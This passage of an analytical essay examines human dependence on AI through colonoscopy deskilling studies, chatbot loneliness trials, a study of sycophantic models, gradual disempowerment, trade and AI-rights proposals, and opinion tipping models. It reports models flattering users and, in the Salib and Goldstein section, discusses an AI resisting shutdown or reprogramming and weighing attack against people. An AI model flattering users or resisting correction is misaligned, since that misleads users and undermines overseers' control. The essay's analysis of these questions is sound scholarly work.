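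Before the software arrived, the detection rate in colonoscopies was 28.4 percent. Afterwards, it was 25.3 percent on days with AI and 22.4 percent on days without. The 6-point drop without AI was too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the earlier period, but after statistical adjustment this difference was small enough to be chance. Comparing only the two later rates would leave out the higher earlier rate and suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 points.

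If the software caused that drop, many favourable trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI, in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors working without AI had become used to having it, they had lost a partner, and the measured difference combined the benefit of AI with the effect of depending on it.

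But the Polish study can't show that the software caused the drop. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for age. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no record of this. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

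The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software, observed over the same months. If detection at similar clinics without AI had fallen by 4 points because of the change in patients, the software could account for only 2 of the 6 points. If detection at those clinics had stayed the same, the software could account for all 6.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion over a longer period in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. One hospital installed similar software in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from January 2021 to December 2023, half with AI and half without, and matched the two groups of patients on recorded characteristics. They tracked changes in detection with a running total that rises when doctors find more adenomas than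 expected and falls when they find fewer.

Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of colonoscopies before the software arrived got better at finding them without it. Doctors who had started below 25 percent neither improved nor declined without it. The stronger doctors' improvement is hard to attribute to luck, because any who had reached 25 percent by luck should have done worse afterwards. In Poland, detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because those starting rates were partly luck.

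An editorial on Okumura's study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring but notes that it covered only one hospital, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on its team. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Experienced doctors may improve over three years anyway. If their detection rate would have risen by 5 points without AI but rose by only 3 after they used it, AI would have held them back even though the rate never fell.

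Neither study took the software away for long, because the doctors still used it in other rooms or on other days. A doctor who is less careful because the software will be back the next day might become more careful again if it never came back. Researchers would have to remove the software for longer to tell inattention from a loss of skill.

Patients care more about avoiding cancer than about their doctor's skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports on a large American analysis of health records that counted interval cancers, which appear after one colonoscopy and before the next is due. With AI, the rate of these cancers was nearly half the rate under earlier practice. Other improvements, such as better cameras or training, may explain part of the difference. But even if doctors become less skilled, patients can still be better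 off as long as the software is reliable and nearly always on.

### Loneliness and the group without a chatbot

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial in which they asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

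By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone in it used a chatbot. The researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect. The trial also can't measure gain or dependence in the ecological sense, because that would require comparison groups that never used a chatbot or stopped using one.

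People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This held even after the researchers accounted for how lonely or sociable each person had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot for company. To find out whether long conversations cause loneliness, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use.

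The random assignment does allow comparisons between kinds of chatbot and conversation. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. This advantage shrank with heavier use, and people who talked to the neutral voice for a long time socialised less than comparable text users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics, so critics and defenders of AI companions could both cite this comparison.

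### Flattery that people prefer

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer otherwise in 51 percent of cases.

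They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants read about an invented conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot made either flattering or more candid. After eight rounds of conversation, people who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship than people who used the more candid one. The effects were larger in the experiment with invented conflicts, at 62 and 28 percent.

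Participants nevertheless rated the flattering responses about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering chatbot is the better partner if we measure benefit by satisfaction, but probably not if we measure it by the state of people's friendships. The friend who never gets an apology also loses something that customer ratings don't measure.

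The experiments compared two chatbots and had no group without AI, so they can't show whether flattery leaves people worse off than having no advice. Willingness to repair the relationship was about half a point lower with the flattering chatbot on a seven-point scale. Suppose it averaged 5.0 with the candid chatbot and 4.5 with the flattering one. If people who talked to nobody also averaged 4.5, the whole gap would be due to candour helping, but if they averaged 5.0, it would be due to flattery doing harm. A group that talked to a human friend would be useful too, because friends also take sides.

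The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation, so some participants may have apologised the next day anyway. They also focused on conflicts in which most people would think the user was wrong. Someone who apologises for everything, or who blames themselves for a partner's cruelty, might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong.

### The group that is hardest to find

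The next table shows which groups each study included.

| Study | With AI | AI withdrawn | Never had it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes, in practice | Yes, on the test | Yes, as far as the trial's own chatbots go |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on some days | No, only the same doctors earlier |
| Okumura and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in some rooms | No, only the same doctors earlier |
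| Fang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, in two versions | No | No |

People who have never used AI are becoming hard to find. At the start of Fang's trial, 47 percent of participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. If researchers had told some of these people to avoid chatbots for a month, the group would have lost AI rather than never having had it. Any harm from dependence would have lowered that group's scores and made the chatbot look more helpful than it was. Future trials could easily make this mistake by treating regular users who are told to stop as an untreated control group.

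A better trial would begin with people who don't use a chatbot. Researchers could ask a third of them to carry on as before, a third to use one for a year, and a third to use one for six months and then stop. Testing everyone at the end would show how much a chatbot helps those still using it and whether those who stopped do worse than those who never started. It might be hard to recruit enough people, and those who still avoid chatbots in 2026 may be unlike everyone else. A school or hospital that has yet to introduce a particular system may be a more practical setting, because it can introduce the system in some classes or departments before others.

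### How the answer changes with time and experience

The harm from dependence may shrink after people lose access. If the 8-point drop in the invented example halved every month, it would be 4 points after one month and 1 after three. Researchers who tested people in the first week would then find a much larger drop than those who waited several months. The harm could also grow with years of use, and a short trial would then miss most of it.

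Existing studies don't settle which is more likely. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis that combined the results of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer courses of AI use. Unless some of the courses lasted several years, this is weak evidence about dependence over that long a period.

The answer probably also depends on experience. The Polish doctors had practiced for decades before they used AI, so they had a skill to lose and could probably recover it. A trainee who uses AI from the first day may never acquire the skill. Withdrawing the software would then hurt the trainee more, even though the trainee had forgotten nothing. Ecologists have a similar problem with young animals raised alongside a partner, because removing the partner later doesn't show how the animals would have developed alone.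 Studies of experienced doctors can't show how AI affects people who are still acquiring a skill. The Turkish trial is better evidence on this because its students were still learning.

### Harm to a few and gain to many

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot. On some scale of wellbeing, 990 of them gain 2 points each and 10 lose 150 each. The average change is a gain of about half a point, so the relation counts as mutualism. If the 10 lose 250 points each instead, the average change is a loss of about half a point, and the relation counts as parasitism. In both cases, 99 percent of users are slightly better off and 1 percent are badly harmed.

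An average doesn't show who is harmed. Most people would object to a product that ruined 10 lives to make 990 others slightly more pleasant, even if the total benefit outweighed the harm.

Trials can also easily miss rare harms. Lopez's estimate of spiral personas implies about one case per 19,000 daily ChatGPT users. If that figure were right, a trial with 981 people would have only about a 5 percent chance of including even one case. A trial could therefore find that a chatbot benefits the typical user but provide almost no evidence about the danger to the most vulnerable. To study that danger, researchers need records from very large numbers of users or a separate study of people at high risk.

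One label can cover a whole population if nearly everyone is affected in the same direction. Otherwise, it is clearer to give each group its own. Peanuts, for example, are good food for most people but can kill someone with an allergy, so food companies print a warning for the people at risk. Similarly, a chatbot might be a mutualist for adults who use it to check their work and a parasite on teenagers who talk to it all night. With separate labels, a company or regulator can see whom to protect without taking the product away from everyone else.

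## Can both persist? Dependence, resources and trade

AI could benefit people now and still displace them later. Writers who expect people and AI to coexist usually assume that the two will keep depending on each other or will need different resources. Those who expect displacement think that AI will come to depend less on people while both still need the same land and energy.

### When institutions stop needing people

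In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI attacking them. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company has to treat its workers well enough to keep them, and a government that relies on income tax needs citizens who earn an income. Voting and consumer choice also push institutions to serve people, but the need for people's work does so even when nobody intends it. If AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

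The nearest existing case is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its revenue from oil or another natural resource. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that halves wages costs it $40, so it has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and content. If it gets only $10 from wages and most of the rest from oil, the same strike costs it $5. A government that could fund itself by taxing data centres would be in a similar position.

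A government can remain accountable to its citizens even when it needs them less. Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the oil revenue. The comparison suggests that institutions built while people are still needed can outlast that need, but that building them afterwards would be risky.

Kulveit and colleagues add in *Position*, a conference version of the paper, that the losses can reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer pays wages could spend more on lobbying, and the laws it wins could make it easier to replace the remaining workers.

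*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, suggests how this could begin. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose one insurer's staff decide claims themselves, while another's approve whatever a chatbot drafts. If the second insurer charges less and takes the first one's customers, the chatbot's priorities will decide more and more claims, even though a person still signs every letter.

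In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this include only feedback that speeds up the loss of influence and leave out the people who would organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers could. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, for instance, protects workers more than the United States does.

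Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human influence less likely. But resistance works best while employers still need the people who resist. A writers' strike costs a studio money only if the studio can't make films without writers, and Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only brief effects. Kulveit and colleagues also suppose that AI would strengthen the police and armies that put down revolts. People therefore probably have more power to set rules now than they will have later. Early rules can last, as Jedlička shows with an 1846 British law that settled a dispute between railway companies over track width.

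Losing influence is also different from dying out. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people, in the extreme case, to "cattle in an industrial farm", and cattle are numerous. People would risk displacement in the ecologist's sense only if AI also took resources that people need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this is possible too, because AI could outbid people for land and energy.

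### What AI still needs from people

For now, AI depends on people far more than people depend on it. Developers need workers to make chips and keep the power on, people to supply text and other data, and governments and landowners to let them build data centres.

AI needs only some people. Suppose a country of 50 million has 500,000 engineers, electricians, miners and officials who keep its AI systems running. These workers could bargain for good treatment by threatening to stop work. The other 49.5 million people would have to rely on the workers' goodwill or on the law. Oil states likewise need oil workers more than they need most of their citizens.

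Some of AI's needs for people may also fade sooner than others. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, points out that developers already train models on text produced by other models, and use AI to judge AI. Replacing human electricians would require capable robots. AI could still need people's permission for as long as they can enforce a refusal, even if it can do everything else for itself.

AI could also reduce the supply of human writing that it still needs to learn from. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error has no reason to post the question on a public question-and-answer site, so other programmers and the next model can't learn from the answers it would have received there. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a Wikipedia article never sees the article's edit button. A fall in activity on such sites would not prove this was happening, because chatbots might be replacing only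 beginners' questions that people had already answered many times. A better test would be to count questions about newly released software, which models can't have learned about from old answers.

It is just as hard to tell how much AI developers need their own researchers. Suppose a company reports that AI writes 90 percent of its code. Even if outsiders could confirm the figure, they couldn't tell from it how much the company needs the people who write or check the other 10 percent. If the company can't release anything without these people, and each of them can now complete up to ten times as many projects, their pay could rise. They would lose their bargaining power once AI could do the last 10 percent too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar path for wages in general, which could rise for a time and then collapse. High wages today are therefore weak evidence that people will remain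 necessary.

Displacement may appear first among young workers, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. But if the number of programmers under 25 fell by 20 percent while the number of nurses of the same age stayed the same, AI might not be the cause. The fall might instead come from higher interest rates, which can hurt software firms more than hospitals, or from an earlier hiring boom that left software firms with too many staff.

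Comparing workers of different ages within the same firms would help explain the loss of beginners' programming jobs. If older programmers' jobs also fell by 18 percent, a slump in software could explain most of the loss. If their jobs increased, AI that does beginners' tasks would be a better explanation, though struggling firms may also keep experienced staff and cut training. Whatever the cause, a firm that hires no beginners will eventually run out of experienced people and may then have to rely on AI.

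### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is a well-known economic reason to expect people to keep some role even if AI becomes better at everything. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than another worker would. Suppose a person can produce one unit of computer code or one unit of care in an hour, while an AI can produce 100 units of code or ten of care. Each unit of care means ten fewer units of code if the AI provides it, but only one fewer if the person does. Total output is therefore highest if the person does care work while the AI writes code.

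Now suppose an AI costs $1 an hour to run and anyone can make another copy. Each copy can provide ten units of care an hour, so competition pushes the price of care down to ten cents a unit. The person can still find work through trade, but they produce only one unit an hour and so earn ten cents an hour, which is too little to live on.

Those ten cents buy more of some things than before. Code now costs one cent a unit, so an hour of care pays for ten units of code, and the person could have written only one in that time. But people also need food and housing, whose prices may not fall as much. If these cost $20 a day, the person would have to work 200 hours a day to pay for them. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

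The result changes if people can't copy AI freely. When chips or electricity are scarce, an hour of AI time costs whatever the highest bidder will pay, so using it for care becomes expensive. In the next table, the AI still produces ten units of care an hour, and only the price of its time changes.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Most a person can earn per hour of care |
| --- | --- |
| $1 | $0.10 |
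| $20 | $2 |
| $200 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $100 |

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that human labour could stay valuable long after AI surpasses it, as in the lower rows of the table, because AI labour might become so valuable elsewhere that it would be wasteful to use it on lesser tasks. This is possible, but people's wages would then depend on AI time staying expensive while developers and chip makers try to make it cheaper. Wages would also halve if AI became twice as good at care and the price of its time stayed the same. And if AI time were expensive because electricity was scarce, people would also have to pay more for heating.

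### Ants, promises and contracts

People who dismiss trade with a far more capable AI because we don't trade with ants overlook the reason we don't, which is that we can't tell ants what we want and they probably couldn't remember or keep a promise. Ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, such as clearing debris from pipes or mending cracks inside walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost a few dollars. For that price they might clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, and a human cleaner would probably charge more. AI systems can talk to us, so the obstacle that prevents trade with ants would not exist between us and them.

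The example shows that a large difference in power doesn't rule out trade. But ants are useful because they can go where people can't, and AI might eventually be able to do everything people can do. A stronger party may also want the weaker one's land more than its labour. A builder who destroys an ants' nest to lay foundations would still need the ground even if the ants could clean pipes.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can, so that people and AI can make promises that both can rely on. Under current law, an AI's owner may switch it off or reprogram it if its goals differ from the owner's. An AI that expected this would have a reason to resist, which would give people who expected resistance a reason to strike first.

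They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the breach. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. In the model, each completed bargain gives both sides three points and leaves them free to trade again. After 1,667 bargains, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

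This calculation assumes that points in the distant future count as much as points now. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, peace would generally just need more bargains to become the better choice. But if a side is impatient enough, no number of bargains is enough. If each bargain counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it within a year might be this impatient.

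Trade also doesn't remove the risk that mistrust will lead to war. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 points by attacking and nothing by trading. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 points, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to keep the peace. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 points, a 17 percent likelihood is enough. Legal rights could therefore make peace possible, and more valuable trade could make it easier, but each side would still need some reason to trust the other.

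Salib and Goldstein support their proposal with evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. All this evidence comes from human groups, none of which could replace the other group's workers with copies of its own.

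One of Salib and Goldstein's historical examples shows how trade can fail to protect the weaker party. Inquisitors in Portugal targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. This drove away trade the country depended on, but the inquisitors kept the assets while others bore much of the cost. Salib and Goldstein conclude that contracts are little use without protection against seizure. People would need that protection too if AI systems became the stronger party.

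Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer. AI systems might still buy land and other resources from people, but only until people had sold them. The scheme would already be at risk in the ten-cent wage example, because an AI that pays a person ten cents for a unit of care saves nothing if another copy would provide it for the same price. Scarce AI time therefore supports both people's livelihoods and peace with AI, since without that scarcity wages collapse and AI systems no longer gain from hiring people.

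### Separate niches, by nature or by law

If AI didn't need the resources people live on, people wouldn't be threatened by competitive exclusion and could survive even with nothing to sell. Bardi, who wrote his essay with the AI model Claude, expects something like this in the long run. At first, people and AI would compete for land, which people need for crops and AI needs for solar panels. But the best places for panels are deserts, where few people live. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

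Bardi then expects AI to move most of its computing into space, where sunlight is about seven times as strong as the average at the best sites on Earth. People would keep the temperate and polar regions. He compares the boundary to a treeline on a mountain, above which grass survives because trees can't grow there to shade it.

Grass is protected above the treeline because trees can't live there, but solar panels still work in a cloudy valley, though they produce less. Bardi accepts that AI could cover such land too. Suppose a hectare gets half as much sunlight as a good desert site, and ordinary panels cover half of it. The panels would produce very roughly 900,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $18,000 at two cents each. A hectare's wheat crop usually sells for far less. Panels cost much more than seed, but an AI company might still be able to outbid a farmer for land that is poor for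 solar power. The valley would remain farmland only if the farmer refused to sell, a law prevented the sale, or AI had so much energy elsewhere that it had no use for the valley.

Even in his hopeful scenario, Bardi expects a smaller human population with simpler technology. AI would mine much of what remained in the ground, and people would recycle the ruins of their old cities. He also hopes that AI will be merciful, but calls this highly speculative.

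People's preference for human work could preserve another niche. Many people still watch human chess players even though programs play far better, and some patients may always want a human nurse. A nurse who pays to watch chess and a chess player who pays for nursing can keep each other employed. But both also have to buy food, and the seller may not want either service, so they need income from outside this exchange.

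Ownership could provide that income. If 1,000 people have equal shares in a data centre that makes $50 million a year, each receives $50,000 without earning wages. If ten of them own it, the other 990 depend on what the owners choose to buy from them or what a government takes in tax. AI's abilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from law and ownership.

A niche that depends on law can last a long time. Nature reserves, for example, protect many animals that would not survive if anyone could build there. But such a niche is less secure than one that depends on a physical limit, such as the altitude above which trees cannot grow, because a legislature can quickly repeal the law. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's influence over governments will decline as their work is needed less, the laws that protect people could weaken just when people depend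 on them most.

### Would there be any warning?

People could respond to displacement more easily if it happened slowly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, and shows that steady progress in AI could have either gradual or sudden effects. Firms reduce their share of people gradually if mixed teams do better than the average of all-human and all-machine teams. If mixing works badly, each firm uses only people or only machines, so the change can be sudden.

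In the second situation, small improvements can have large effects. Suppose all-human firms make a product for $100, while the cost for all-machine firms falls from $101 to $99. Customers switch and the all-human firms close, although the machine firms' cost fell by only about 2 percent. A government could have anticipated this a year earlier from the small gap between the two costs, but not from the number of jobs in the industry, so governments that want to prepare should watch costs as well as employment.

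Opinions might also change abruptly. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Each person or AI agent holds one of two opinions, such as for or against operating on a patient. Each has its own leaning, and they influence one another in pairs and in groups of three. For some strengths of influence, a tiny increase in AI's share of the population reverses the average opinion.

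A simpler version of the model, with only pairwise interactions, shows how this can happen. Suppose people lean towards operating, AI agents lean equally against it, and the average opinion strongly influences everyone. If the leaning is set to 0.5 and the influence to 2, a population that is 49 percent AI settles with more than 95 percent in favour of operating. At 51 percent AI, more than 95 percent are against, so a small change in the mix has reversed most people's opinions.

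The tipping point can be much lower than half. In Contucci and colleagues' model, it falls when AI agents influence one another more strongly and rises when people influence one another more strongly. A medical team that discusses a case together might therefore be harder to tip than one whose members each consult a chatbot alone.

The model is far from a forecast. It assumes that everyone is in contact with everyone else, and the researchers chose the strengths of influence instead of estimating them from data. They also calculated only where opinion finally settles, not how long it takes, and a medical team may have to decide before then. The model doesn't include births, deaths or wages, so a sudden change of opinion in it isn't competitive exclusion.

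The model could still be relevant to whether people persist if their niche depends on law. Suppose voters support keeping farmland for food, and many discuss politics with AI agents that favour data centres. Support for keeping the farmland might hold steady for years and then collapse within one election. To judge whether this is realistic, researchers would need to measure how strongly people and chatbots influence each other on such questions and how quickly opinions change.
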